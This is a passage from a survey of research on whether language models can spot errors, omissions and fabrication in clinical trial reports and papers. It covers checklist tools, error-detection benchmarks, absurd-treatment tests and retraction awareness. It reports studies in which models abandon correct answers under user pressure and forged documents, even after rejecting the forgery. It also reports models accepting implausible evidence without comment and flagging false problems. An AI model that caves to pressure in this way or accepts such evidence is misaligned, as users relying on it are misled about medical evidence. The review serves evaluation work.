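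Kurate excluded 2,287 of the papers (52.6%), flagged 1,835 and included 225. The most common grounds for exclusion were selective reporting or unhandled multiple comparisons (59.4% of the excluded papers), problems with registration or with specifying the outcomes in advance (41.6%) and problems with randomisation (31.1%). A paper could fail on several grounds. Many honest trials have such faults, so the exclusion rate is not an estimate of how many trials are untrustworthy. When reviewers applied the candidate checks for INSPECT-SR to 95 trials, they had serious concerns about the authenticity of only 6%.

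Vowels and Cummins acknowledge that nobody has yet compared Kurate's verdicts with those of experts. They also haven't tested whether Kurate would reach the same verdicts if it processed the papers again. Some results are hard to interpret without such tests. Kurate excluded 72 of the 280 papers it had graded A, because a single serious fault overrides the grade. It excluded 63.0% of cancer papers but only 50.5% of papers on reproduction and pregnancy, although it gave the cancer papers a higher average score. Just 4.3% of papers from before 2000 received a C or better, compared with 71.0% of those from 2020 onwards. Trials may have improved, but older ones also have fewer registry entries and protocols for Kurate to find.

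To limit false alarms, Kurate reduces or removes the penalty for missing information and alerts the user if other signs suggest that it failed to read part of a paper properly. Otherwise, a badly scanned page could make a careful trial look as if it had withheld information.

### Noticing what is missing

Missing facts, such as when recruitment took place, how many people dropped out or who approved the trial, are often more suspicious than wrong ones. The best evidence on whether models notice such gaps comes from *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (He, Bian and colleagues, 2025). CONSORT is a checklist of what every trial report should contain. The researchers gave 16 models the text of 150 trials published between 2020 and 2025. For each of 37 items, the model had to decide whether the report complied, did not comply, or did not need to because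 the item was irrelevant to that trial. Two methodologists had already judged every item independently, and a third settled disagreements.

The models were good at recognising properly reported items but bad at finding non-compliant ones. He et al. measured this with the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's flags that are right with the share of real cases it finds, and is 1 for a perfect performance. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.887 on compliant items. On non-compliant items, the best score was 0.385, from GPT-5 mini, and GPT-4o scored 0.166. If the two shares are equal, a score of 0.385 means that more than 60% of the model's flags are wrong and that it misses more than 60% of real omissions.

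This weakness is hard to see in the overall accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 80.6% of all items correctly, but a program that called every item compliant would have scored 69.7%.

The most frequent mistake was to confuse "not reported" with "not applicable". Under CONSORT, authors should report any important changes to their methods after the trial began. When a paper mentioned no changes, models tended to mark the item as not applicable, whereas the experts marked it as not reported. Many human readers would probably agree with the models, since authors who changed nothing may see no need to say so. Another common error, which is harder to excuse, was to treat a computer-generated random sequence as proof that the staff recruiting patients could not see the next assignment. Staff may still be able to see it even when a computer generated the sequence.

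Some of the poor performance may come from how He and colleagues asked the question. They told each model to list only the items that were non-compliant or not applicable, and counted everything else as compliant. An item the model skipped was therefore recorded the same way as one it had checked and found properly reported. Asking about each item separately, and requiring a quotation as Kurate does, might produce better results. The models also didn't see the tables and figures, which could have led them to report omissions that weren't there, but doesn't explain why they overlooked so many real ones.

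The study's experts found that 56.0% of the trials did not adequately report their recruitment dates, which a model needs to apply INSPECT-AI's registration rule. In those cases the right output is "unclear", and a model that supplies a plausible date instead could create a false concern or hide a real one. High marks on CONSORT would not make a trial believable, because, as *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* (Mo, Arora and colleagues, 2026) points out, a report can follow a reporting standard without being truthful.

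### Comparing the planned outcome with the reported one

Authors sometimes switch outcomes, registering one main outcome and then presenting another, usually because it gave a better result. To detect this, a reader has to decide whether two descriptions refer to the same outcome, which isn't always obvious. "Log HbA1c" and "glycaemic control" count as a match because HbA1c is a measure of blood sugar, but "blood pressure" and "systolic BP" do not, because systolic pressure is only part of blood pressure.

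*Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) tested four open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on 2,496 such pairs. The work dates from the 2024/25 academic year and used small models, so the results are weak evidence of what current models can do. The best system, a majority vote of OLMo, Mistral and BioMistral, classified 90% of pairs correctly and had an F1 score of 0.78 for matches. BERT, an older and smaller type of language model, had reached 0.87 to 0.90 in an earlier study after training on labelled pairs. That study's dataset contained duplicates, which made the task easier.

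The 90% figure overstates the system's performance, because nearly four in five of the pairs were mismatches. The system recognised only 79% of the true matches, and in a screening tool each one it missed would become a false report of outcome switching. Suppose that ten trials in 100 have a switched outcome and the system performs as it did on the test pairs. It would catch about nine of the ten, but it would also flag about 19 of the 90 trials without a switched outcome, so about two in three flags would be wrong.

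Stricter instructions could make this worse. Ajdovec and colleagues noticed that OLMo accepted partly reported outcomes, so they told the models to require every component. OLMo improved slightly, but Llama 3 went from recognising 58% of the true matches to 33%. Ajdovec and colleagues also asked the models to explain their verdicts. They judged more than half of the explanations useful, but about one in ten contained something the model had made up.

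These models had an easier task than a real checker, because somebody had already extracted both outcomes from the documents. A real checker would have to find the original registry entry, identify the main outcome in the paper and compare the two, and could make a mistake at any step.

### How one misread digit creates an impossible mean

Extraction errors do the most damage in numerical checks, because these are designed to detect tiny discrepancies. Suppose a table reports a mean pain score of 3.48 for 25 people, each scored in whole points. The total is 87, a whole number, so the mean is possible. If a model reads the 8 as a 3, the mean becomes 3.43, which would require a total between 85.6 and 85.9. No whole number lies in that range, so the mean fails GRIM and a sound trial appears to contain an impossible result.

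The same thing can happen when the model reads every digit correctly. If the trial randomised 26 people and analysed 25, the report will contain both numbers. If the model uses 26, a mean of 3.48 would need a total between 90.4 and 90.6, which is also impossible. Kurate made this kind of mistake in eight of its 46 test cases.

Small error rates add up over a table. A baseline table with ten whole-number variables in each of two groups of 25 has 20 means. In groups of this size, about three-quarters of wrong decimal endings will fail GRIM. If a model gets the decimals wrong in 1% of cells, independently of each other, about 14% of sound tables will contain at least one false failure. If it gets them wrong in 5% of cells, more than half will.

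Carlisle's baseline test is less sensitive to the last digit, but a misread number can also change its result. If two groups of 50 have average ages of 52.1 and 53.4 with a standard deviation of 10, the difference has a p-value of about 0.52. Misreading 53.4 as 58.4 lowers the p-value to 0.002, which makes the ages look too different for randomly assigned groups.

Misreading a table can also hide a problem, because the misread value may be possible when the printed one was not. GRIM cannot detect a mistake in the whole-number part, since 8.48 is as possible for 25 people as 3.48. Checking every failure against the original page takes little time and will remove most of the false alarms, but it won't find problems that a misreading hid. To find those, somebody would have to check the other cells too, or have a second system read the table independently.

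Researchers who automate systematic reviews have had the same difficulty. *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025) notes that AutoLit, an earlier extraction tool, still needed substantial human oversight, especially for complex or numerical data in tables.

### What to leave to code

These results support using the model to read and extract information, and ordinary code to do the calculations and lookups. INSPECT-AI already works largely this way. *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (2026) recommends a similar approach to checking manuscripts that a model has helped to write, using fixed procedures wherever they are sufficient and a model's judgement only for questions that need it.

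Current models can often do the arithmetic for GRIM without running code. Code is still preferable because it gives the same answer every time and records the numbers and rules it used. If a mean fails the test, a reader can see whether the program used 25 or 26 people and how it rounded exact halves. When a model answers without code, it is harder to tell whether it misread a table cell or miscalculated.

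However, running a check in code doesn't show whether the check applies. A GRIM program will run on any mean, even one that doesn't meet the test's conditions, so somebody has to read the methods section to work out what kind of data each mean summarizes. A language model may be well suited to this, and to identifying which p-values came from adjusted analyses or whether the investigators stratified the allocation by age.

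None of these studies reports how often a current model with access to code correctly applies GRIM or a baseline test to a real trial report. Vowels and Cummins state that Kurate does not run GRIM or GRIMMER, and INSPECT-AI has no numerical checks. In July 2026, Mo and colleagues wrote that no integrated system yet combined statistical, textual, image and network checks, and they treated automating checks like those in INSPECT-SR as future work.

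A newer model would probably do better than the older figures suggest, because the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier and newer ones are much better at reading documents and writing programs. GRIM takes only a few lines of code, so the calculation should cause little trouble. The model is more likely to misread a cell, use the wrong number of participants, or apply a check to data it doesn't suit. A good test would count these three errors separately. It would also include many sound trials to measure false alarms, since a model that flagged every table would catch every forgery.

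## How well do models find errors in whole papers without a checklist?

The systems in the previous section worked from a checklist. In the experiments below, a model receives a whole paper with a much more open instruction, such as to list every error or write a referee's report. An open search could find faults that no checklist mentions. But most of the papers tested come from mathematics, physics, computing or psychology, so the results are only indirect evidence of how well models would find errors in reports of clinical trials.

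Human reviewers don't set a high standard. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* cites an experiment in which researchers planted nine significant errors in trial manuscripts. Peer reviewers found three on average, and nearly a quarter found one or none.

### Errors that authors admitted

Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, built a test called SPOT from 83 papers in ten fields. The papers contain 91 errors, all acknowledged by the original authors and serious enough to lead to a correction or a retraction. Of these, 37 are faulty equations or proofs, 27 (30%) are duplicated or manipulated images, and 18 are mismatches between text, tables and figures. Only four involve misused statistics.

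Each model received a paper's text and images and had to list every error and its location. OpenAI's o3 did best. It found 21.1% of the known errors (recall), and 6.1% of the problems it reported matched a known error (precision). Its results also varied between attempts, and it found 37.8% of the errors at least once when given four attempts at each paper.

Images account for part of the low score. Even with four attempts, o3 found none of the duplicated images. GPT-4.1, a weaker model overall, found 44% of them. In the 48 cases that didn't depend on a figure, o3's recall was about 35%.

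The precision figure is strict because Son and colleagues counted every report outside their list as false, even though a paper may contain errors that nobody has listed. They asked experts to examine some of these reports, and only one was judged probably right. It identified a surface area printed in square centimetres instead of square metres. In the same paper, o3 wrongly reported that two acid concentrations contradicted each other, when one was measured before mixing and the other afterwards. A model could similarly mistake a difference between the number of people randomised in a trial and the number analysed for a contradiction.

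### From 21% to 90%

A year later, Google reported a much higher score on part of SPOT. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that splits a paper into sections and gives the harder ones more computing time. Separate agents check each section with the full paper as context, and another agent merges their reports. The system found 89.7% of the 29 errors in 26 mathematics and computing papers, compared with 55.2% for a single request to the underlying model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

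The 21% and 90% results, a year apart, are not directly comparable because the tests covered different errors and graded answers differently. The 21.1% covers all 91 errors, including the images that o3 could not judge, while Google's subset contains only faulty equations and proofs. o3 did best on this category, finding 62.6% of these errors in four attempts. SPOT required a model to name the right location as well as the right error, whereas Jayaram and colleagues accepted any description that was logically equivalent to the known error. One of them then checked each grade by hand.

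The comparison between 55.2% and 89.7% is fairer because the papers, the grader and the model were the same. These scores correspond to 16 and 26 errors found, so the gain is large but the sample is small. The system can also search Google, where it may have found withdrawal notices, which are often public. The score doesn't account for false reports.

Google also offered the tool to authors who were about to submit papers to two computing conferences. More than 90% of those who answered a survey found the feedback mostly or very helpful, but only 56% at one conference and 65% at the other said it was mostly or entirely factual. Authors can tolerate some false reports because they know their own work and can dismiss them quickly, which would be much harder for someone reading a stranger's trial.

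### Errors planted in manuscripts

To know which errors a model should find, Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 manuscripts submitted to a machine learning conference. Two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, then reviewed the manuscripts. Alharbi left the evidence contradicting each error in the manuscript. For example, the abstract might claim a 2.5-fold increase in speed while the results still gave 2.25.

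When asked for an ordinary review, the models found 12.1% of the errors. Asking them to cross-check numbers, figures and references raised this to 22.2%. The table gives the results for the ordinary review when the models saw only the text.

| Planted error | Pixtral-Large | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid p-value or statistical claim | 67% | 28% |
| Altered number | 36% | 1% |
| Reversed trend | 0% | 0% |

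The invalid p-values were probably easier because the contradiction was often within a single sentence, such as one that called a result significant and gave p = 0.08. To catch an altered number, a model has to compare a value in the abstract with a table several pages later. Adding the figures made both models worse overall.

The models found errors at about the same rate and gave similar scores whether a manuscript named no authors, authors from highly ranked universities, or authors from invented small institutions. They reviewed every manuscript in all three versions. Because the small institutions were fictitious, the experiment didn't test for prejudice against real universities or countries.

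Both models were old by August 2026, so their detection rates are a poor guide to what current models can do. Newer models may still have trouble reflecting errors in their overall judgment of a paper. In *PaperAnchor* (2026), three models reviewed 60 papers with and without planted errors. Planting five wrong numbers lowered the average score by less than 3.5 points out of 100, although the reviews often quoted the wrong values. Anyone who uses a model to screen trials should therefore read the problems it lists and not rely on its overall score.

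### Contradictions lost in a long paper

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) may help explain why models miss contradictions they can recognise. Four models answered a 77-item questionnaire about each of 24 papers on whether a virus related to one found in mice causes breast cancer. One item asked for contradictions. A human reader had found 13. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each found one of them, and the other two models found none.

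The researchers then gave the models only the passages, tables or figures that contained the contradictions. GPT-5 found 12 of the 13, Gemini 2.5 Flash found 11 and GPT-5 Nano found nine. The fourth model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, returned no answers because of technical limits on its use.

The researchers blame the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, but that seems doubtful because every model could accept at least 128,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and the papers in SPOT averaged about 13,000. More likely, a model answering 77 questions did not compare every statement in the paper with every other. Isolating the passages also narrowed the search. Since each passage contained a known contradiction, the result doesn't show how often the models would have reported a contradiction in a passage that had none.

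The models raised some false alarms in the full papers. GPT-5 reported two contradictions that weren't there and GPT-5 Nano reported four, including false inconsistencies in sample sizes and in a table of counts. Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed that the numbers in a subgroup did not add up, although its own answer showed that they did. But GPT-5 found five real contradictions that the human reader had missed, so the list of 13 was incomplete.

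Models can find more errors when they read a paper in pieces, even when nobody knows where the errors are. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAIReview, an open-source tool that checks one passage at a time against the neighbouring text and a running summary of the paper. They planted errors in papers from eight subject areas. Using GPT-5.5, the tool found 71.6% of the errors, compared with 59.8% when the same model read the paper in one go. The summary matters because a trial's abstract may contradict a table ten pages later even though neither looks wrong by itself.

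### How many of the reported problems are real?

A model that reports enough problems will eventually report a real one, so detection rates mean little without some count of the false reports. False reports are difficult to count because somebody has to judge every reported problem.

Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, tested models on 245 papers that their authors had withdrawn from a preprint server after finding a critical error. Each model could report up to five problems per paper. o3 read the papers as PDFs and, for 48.2% of them, found the error that their authors had described.

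To estimate precision, Zhang and Abernethy had two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, check each reported problem against the paper. A problem counted as real only if both models accepted it. On average, 29.5% of the problems o3 reported counted as real, nearly five times its precision on SPOT. The two tests used different papers, and unlike SPOT, this one could count a problem as real even if it didn't match a known error.

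The acceptance rate also depended heavily on the judge. Gemini alone accepted 55.0% of o3's reports, while o3 accepted 36.9% of its own. Requiring both to agree is stricter, but the two models may share misunderstandings, and Zhang and Abernethy acknowledge that they had no gold standard. Every paper in the test also contained a serious error, so the test didn't measure how often a model would report one in a sound paper.

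o3 rejected most of its own reports, which suggests that having a model recheck its reports is worthwhile. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a checker for published AI papers in which GPT-5 first lists objective mistakes, then makes a second pass to remove those it considers false.

The best recent figures come from *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026), which tested 12 systems on 30 recent papers in astrophysics and machine learning. The systems reviewed clean copies and copies with planted errors. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the flags on clean copies were clearly false. Complaints about mathematics were the least reliable, with 30% false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Code checked the numerical complaints, but panels of models judged many of the others.

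Clean papers can receive many flags even when few of those flags are false. Skepthical, a system that the same researchers built, raised 106 flags on the 15 clean astrophysics papers, or about seven per paper. Only about three of the 106 were clearly false, and the rest were real or ambiguous. Ordinary papers evidently contain plenty to criticise even without a planted error. If trial reports are similar, a list of seven real faults would be normal and not by itself a reason to suspect fabrication.

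When Nguyen and colleagues put OpenAIReview online, users approved of more comments than they disliked, by a ratio of 1.44 to 1. Most of their objections were to nitpicks and false reports of errors.

### Where performance stood in late 2026

Zubeldia and colleagues also showed how much the instructions matter by comparing a one-sentence request for a referee's report with detailed instructions on what to check. The table gives the share of planted numerical errors each system found, first for astrophysics and then for machine learning. These errors included swapped digits, percentages that added up to more than 100, and numbers in the abstract that differed slightly from those in the text.

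| System | One-sentence request | Detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80%, 80% | 80%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56%, 56% | 79%, 84% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13%, 4% | 58%, 58% |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.7 with tools) | 42%, 42% | 91%, 87% |

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could run programs in both conditions. On the astrophysics papers, it wrote 21 scripts when given detailed instructions and none when given the short request. A user who uploads a paper and simply asks for a review may therefore get much less checking than the system can do.

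Newer models have also been tested on errors that nobody planted. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, includes a test of 11 models on 200 mathematics papers with 717 problems that the authors themselves had identified. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found 77.4% of the problems, including 45 of the 47 serious ones, while Claude Opus 5.5 found 53.8% and Claude Fable 5.1 51.9%. Even GPT-6 Astra found every listed problem in only 92 of the 200 papers. On average, the models found half of the problems in formal results but only 35% of the overstated claims in the text.

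The nearest test to clinical research is in psychology. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten papers, using error types drawn partly from INSPECT-SR. GPT-5.5 found the most, 71, and all the systems together found 93. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments, or about 51 per paper. Litvak did not check whether the comments that did not match a planted error were right, so the test does not measure false alarms.

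All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statements about preregistration and about reporting all measures and exclusions, and no system flagged their absence. Models also tended to miss omissions when researchers gave them the CONSORT checklist, and an open search directs them even less to look for missing information. Asking specifically about registration or dropouts is therefore probably safer than asking a model to find errors in general.

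On this evidence, the best systems of late 2026 find most numerical conflicts in a paper if they have good instructions. They do far better than the 2025 results on SPOT suggest, although performance varies widely between models. None of these experiments measured how well models detect fabricated trials.

### Why a consistent fabrication is different

If an experimenter plants a contradiction by changing a number in a paper's abstract, the original number is still in the results, so a careful reader can spot the mismatch without knowing the field. An invented trial may contain no such contradiction.

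A paper can be internally consistent even if its trial was invented. A forger could fill a spreadsheet with made-up blood pressures for 200 people, in which pressure falls by an average of 12 points on the drug and 4 on the placebo. Software would calculate the standard deviations and p-values, and the forger would copy them accurately into the paper. If the forger then mistyped 12 as 21 in the abstract, a good model would find the typing error, but correcting it would only make the paper consistent again.

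The test sets also leave out many of the cases most like fabrication. Son and colleagues removed errors that a reader could detect only with outside evidence, such as an image copied from another paper. They also kept only errors that the papers' authors had admitted, and people who invent data seldom admit it. Zhang and Abernethy removed papers withdrawn because of unreliable raw data. These exclusions are sensible when testing what a model can find in a manuscript, but they make a high score little evidence that a model can detect skilful forgery. The duplicated images in SPOT are closer to fabrication, but trial reports seldom rely on the kind of laboratory image that people duplicate.

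Skill at finding errors should still help models detect careless forgeries. In one of the false trials that Carlisle caught without participant records, 21 of 23 p-values were wrong, and a current model with access to code might well notice that. But the benefit depends on how many forgers are careless. If one fabricated trial in four contained a visible conflict and a model found 80% of such conflicts, it would catch one fabricated trial in five.

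To catch the others, a model would have to compare the report with something outside it, such as the registry, the authors' other papers, or what is known about the disease. The citation errors that Zubeldia and colleagues planted posed a similar problem, because a system had to read the cited paper to find many of them. In astrophysics, Skepthical, which always retrieved the cited papers, found 46.7% of these errors, while no other system found more than 26.7%. Claude Code could have downloaded the cited papers but never did. A model with web access might likewise never open a trial's registry entry unless its instructions require it to.

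On machine learning papers, several systems found nearly 60% of the citation errors without retrieving any sources, probably because their training data covered that literature well. In medicine, a model might likewise flag an implausible result for a common blood pressure drug, which hundreds of trials have tested, but miss an equally implausible one for a rarely studied treatment.

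## Do models doubt supplied evidence when nobody asks?

Someone who uploads a trial report usually asks whether the treatment works, not whether the data are real, so a model that can find errors on request may never look for them. The closest experiments used absurd treatments, retracted articles and a forged prescription rather than realistic fabricated trials. They suggest that models seldom volunteer doubts, but most of the models tested were small or are now outdated.

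### Trials of bowling balls and mustard gas

In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) built a test called MedCounterFact from 203 questions based on Cochrane reviews. Each question asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with a treatment compared with an alternative. It comes with the abstracts or full texts of the real trials that answer it, an average of about two per question. A language model then replaced the treatment's name throughout the question and the trials, leaving everything else unchanged.

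| Replacement | Examples | Why it should raise doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense words | "blirbex" | The model knows of no such treatment |
| Unrelated medical treatments | Penicillin, insulin | The treatment is usually for something else |
| Everyday objects | Bowling ball, SIM card | The object has no medical use |
| Toxic or illegal substances | Mustard gas, heroin | The substance is dangerous |

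If an overdose of a substance could kill, the researchers added "toxic dose" to its name. They ended up with 809 altered questions because the model making the substitutions refused to write three of the toxic ones.

Nine models answered the questions, both in free text and as multiple choice with the options "higher", "lower", "no difference" and "uncertain". They ranged from open models with 7 billion parameters to Llama 3.1 405B, and included GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

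The evidence adherence rate is the share of answers that match the conclusion of the original review. For example, if the real trials showed that a drug lowered the risk of stroke, and the altered evidence replaces the drug with bowling balls, a model adheres to that evidence by answering that bowling balls lower the risk. A high rate is not necessarily good. The uncertain rate is the share of answers that were "uncertain". The two rates may not add up to 100%, because a model can also misread the trials.

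When the models saw only the question, they gave uncertain answers more often than for the real treatments and matched the original conclusion less often, so their answers partly reflected the implausibility of the replacements. Once they also had the trials, they answered much as they had for the real treatments, and it made little difference whether the replacement was a nonsense word or a poison. Telling a model to answer as an experienced clinician and Cochrane reviewer had no effect. A sample of 1,600 answers contained no refusals.

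A sceptical prompt told models to question the plausibility of each claim and lean towards "uncertain" if the evidence looked weak or implausible. Models chose "uncertain" more often, but the prompt barely helped them tell absurd evidence from real evidence. On average, each model answered "uncertain" less than 13 percentage points more often for the altered trials than for the originals. Everyday objects caused hardly any extra uncertainty. Larger models were no more sensitive than smaller ones, and neither was a model with extra medical training.

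Mo and colleagues then used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify the reasoning that the models wrote before answering. Few models clearly recognised the problem, and almost none did once they had the trials. One did object that cocaine would not be part of HIV treatment and questioned the article's reliability. Others noticed something odd but explained it away, including one that suggested "SIM card" might mean "a type of flat, possibly absorbable or minimal space-occupying material". Many showed no sign of noticing anything. One, for example, planned its calculations for the "ladder" arm of an HIV trial without comment. For toxic substances, up to 80% of the responses based on trials showed no awareness of the problem.

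An experiment with the word "toaster" suggests how this might happen. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell objects from treatments using the internal activity of Qwen2.5-7B, then tracked "toaster" through altered trials. The model at first represented the word as an object, but after about six mentions it represented it as a treatment. Scattering the word through random sentences from trials did not have this effect, so its consistent use as a treatment probably caused the change. The experiment tested only one word in one small model.

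### From absurd treatments to believable forgeries

These results are discouraging, because a trial of bowling balls should be easier to doubt than an invented set of blood pressures. But the two tasks depend on different clues. A fabricated trial usually tests a sensible treatment and reports false numbers, whereas the numbers in MedCounterFact come from trials that Cochrane reviewers had accepted, so GRIM and the baseline checks would find little wrong with them. A model might accept bowling balls as a treatment and still notice an impossible mean, or the reverse.

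Some of the models' trust was also reasonable. "Blirbex" could be a new drug, and a model that rejected every unfamiliar name would be useless for recent research. The questions also asked what the evidence showed, so "lower" could correctly describe a trial that the reader should not believe. The multiple-choice format had no option for saying that a trial was unbelievable, and its definition of "uncertain" mentioned only imprecise, low-certainty or missing evidence.

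The free-text answers weaken this defence. Models could have reported the result and added a warning, but they followed the evidence there too. A person who asks about mustard gas needs that warning even if the model has read the trial correctly.

All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and the two commercial ones were the smaller, cheaper models in their families. Developers have since released much stronger models, which may well flag a trial of bowling balls. But that wouldn't show whether they would also flag a plausible fabricated trial of a blood pressure drug.

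### Do models know which articles journals have retracted?

A model that knew a trial had been retracted could warn the user without checking the trial's numbers. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested whether three open models had such knowledge without internet access. Thelwall gave the models the titles and abstracts of 161 articles and asked whether each had been retracted. All 161 had attracted a lot of attention online and had been retracted before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended.

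GPT OSS 120B wrongly answered "no" for 82% of the articles, Gemma 3 27B for 84% and DeepSeek R1 70B for 88%. All three identified the same 14 retractions, and fewer than one such match would be expected by chance, so they had retained some information. But their explanations were often wrong. For example, Gemma attributed the retraction of a superconductivity paper partly to data fabrication, while the journal's notice cited problems with the origin of the materials, the measurements and the data processing.

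Thelwall also asked the models about 34,070 articles that journals had not retracted. When the models read the full texts, they falsely claimed a retraction 55 times and answered correctly nearly 49,000 times, an error rate of 0.11%. Almost as many replies were unusable because they contained no answer or did not follow the required format.

Even this low error rate could produce more false claims of retraction than true ones, because retractions are rare. Suppose journals have retracted 200 of 100,000 articles. A model that recognised 18% of the retracted articles and wrongly flagged 0.11% of the others would report 36 retractions correctly and about 110 incorrectly.

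The same models became far more critical when Thelwall asked whether the articles contained "clear errors" in their methods. Gemma reported such errors in at least 97% of the articles in every journal, and GPT OSS in 58% to 95% across journals. Thelwall checked 30 articles and found only two cases in which the reported errors looked plausible. Changing the question's wording could therefore take a model from almost never objecting to almost always objecting, without making it much better at choosing which articles to doubt.

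Gaps in training data may partly explain why models miss retractions. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) examined peS2o, a large collection of scientific papers used to train models. The researchers estimated that it contained about 12,000 retracted papers, including nearly half of the retracted health and biology papers they searched for. For 79% of a sample of 145 retracted papers, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. News reports elsewhere in a model's training data may cover some retractions, especially in famous cases.

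When nobody mentions retraction, models seldom bring it up. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which ChatGPT 4o-mini wrote 6,510 quality reports on 217 retracted or otherwise suspect papers. None of the reports mentioned a retraction or any concern about reliability. The University of Sheffield's *New research suggests ChatGPT ignores article retractions and errors* reports that the same team also asked ChatGPT ten times whether each of 61 claims from retracted articles was true, and two thirds of its answers were positive.

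Web search can help if the model uses it. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (2026) reports how Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested nine free tools on 15 retracted articles between June and September 2025. They first asked for an overview of each article's topic and a list of relevant papers, without mentioning retraction. Microsoft Copilot included the retracted article without a warning in two of the 15 cases (13%), and SciSpace, a tool for researchers, did so in eight (53%). Responses that left out the article counted as correct, so these figures understate how often the tools failed to warn about retracted articles they used.

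Labenbacher and colleagues also asked each tool to summarise the article, say whether it was retracted and explain why. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering every question correctly for eight of the 15 articles. None of the three research tools did so for any article. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a similar result for 21 chatbots, which gave different answers when given the same prompt again.

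A model may also repeat a fabrication that is disclosed in its source. In 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania and posted two fake studies of it. At least one stated that the whole paper was made up. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT treated the condition as real. In 2026, according to Futurism, ChatGPT called it probably made up, then a few days later said it was real. The chatbots presumably got the claim from training data or a web search, so their input may not have included the paper's disclaimer, whereas a copy uploaded by a user would have.

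### Recognising a forgery and yielding anyway

Noticing that a document is unreliable doesn't always stop a model from following it. In *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough*, Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested four open models that can read medical images on yes/no questions about scans, such as whether both kidneys were visible. After a correct answer, a scripted user disagreed for up to ten turns while the model could still see the scan. In half the conversations, the user also attached a fabricated prescription that gave the wrong answer as its diagnosis.

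In the main experiment, the models' instructions didn't mention that any documents were fake. The models abandoned 80.1% of their correct answers, mostly because of the arguing, since the rate was about 81% with the forged prescription and 79% without it.

These averages combine opposite effects. When the user simply insisted, Qwen2.5-VL-7B abandoned 45.9% of its correct answers without the prescription and 89.6% with it. When the user cited specialists, the prescription lowered the rate for a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B, from 77.7% to 50.9%. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the document led the newer model to re-examine the scan.

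In 915 conversations, a model rejected the prescription as evidence while still giving the correct answer, but in 362 of them (40%) it later switched to the wrong answer. Qwen3-VL-8B switched in 11% of such conversations, compared with 77% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When the instructions did disclose that the documents were synthetic, Qwen3-VL-8B still switched to the wrong answer 343 times, and in 220 of those cases it rejected the prescription in the same reply that gave the wrong answer.

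All four models were small (at most 8 billion parameters), and the prescription was crude, with placeholder names for the doctor and patient. The user also pressed the models hard, which people who upload a trial usually don't do. But the results show that researchers should check both whether a model detects a problem and what it finally answers.

A model can also recognise a falsehood but still answer incorrectly because it can't find the truth. This sometimes happened in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), where Claude 4.5 Sonnet detected 78% of the false premises in questions about the news but answered only 46% of the questions correctly. Detection alone would still help someone reading a suspect trial, because the model would at least have warned them.

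### How far a result moves a model's judgement

A model that takes a trial at face value must still determine how much weight to give it. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, tested this with real biological data. Each model received a hypothesis, for example that a drug increases the activity of a certain gene in a type of cancer cell, followed by up to 16 results from related experiments. It then gave the probability that the hypothesis was true. Half of the hypotheses were true.

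Given one true and one false hypothesis, Claude Opus 5 would rate the true one as more likely about 75% of the time, and GPT-5.6-Sol about 74%. But neither model's probabilities were significantly more accurate than always answering 50%, as measured by the squared gap between each probability and the outcome.

The models also overreacted to individual results. Qwen3 answering without reasoning first overreacted the most. When a result changed its odds by a factor of ten, the outcomes justified a factor of only about 1.35 on average. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol also overreacted, but less. In the drug experiments, Opus 5 also gave more weight to broad summaries across the genome than to more directly relevant measurements.

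If models read trials the same way, one striking fabricated result could influence them too much even when other trials disagree with it. But Igoe and colleagues used short, structured summaries of genuine data and did not ask whether a result might be false. Their test measures how models weigh evidence they have accepted, so it can't show whether models would reject a forgery.

### The gap between ability and use

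To show that a model failed to use an ability, researchers must also show that it has the ability. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) compares models' ability to recognize false statements with their use of that ability when nobody asks. Researchers gave seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, false statements from academic subjects such as medicine and history. In one version, the user asked whether the statement was true. In the others, a student asked for study resources about it or a professor asked for related papers.

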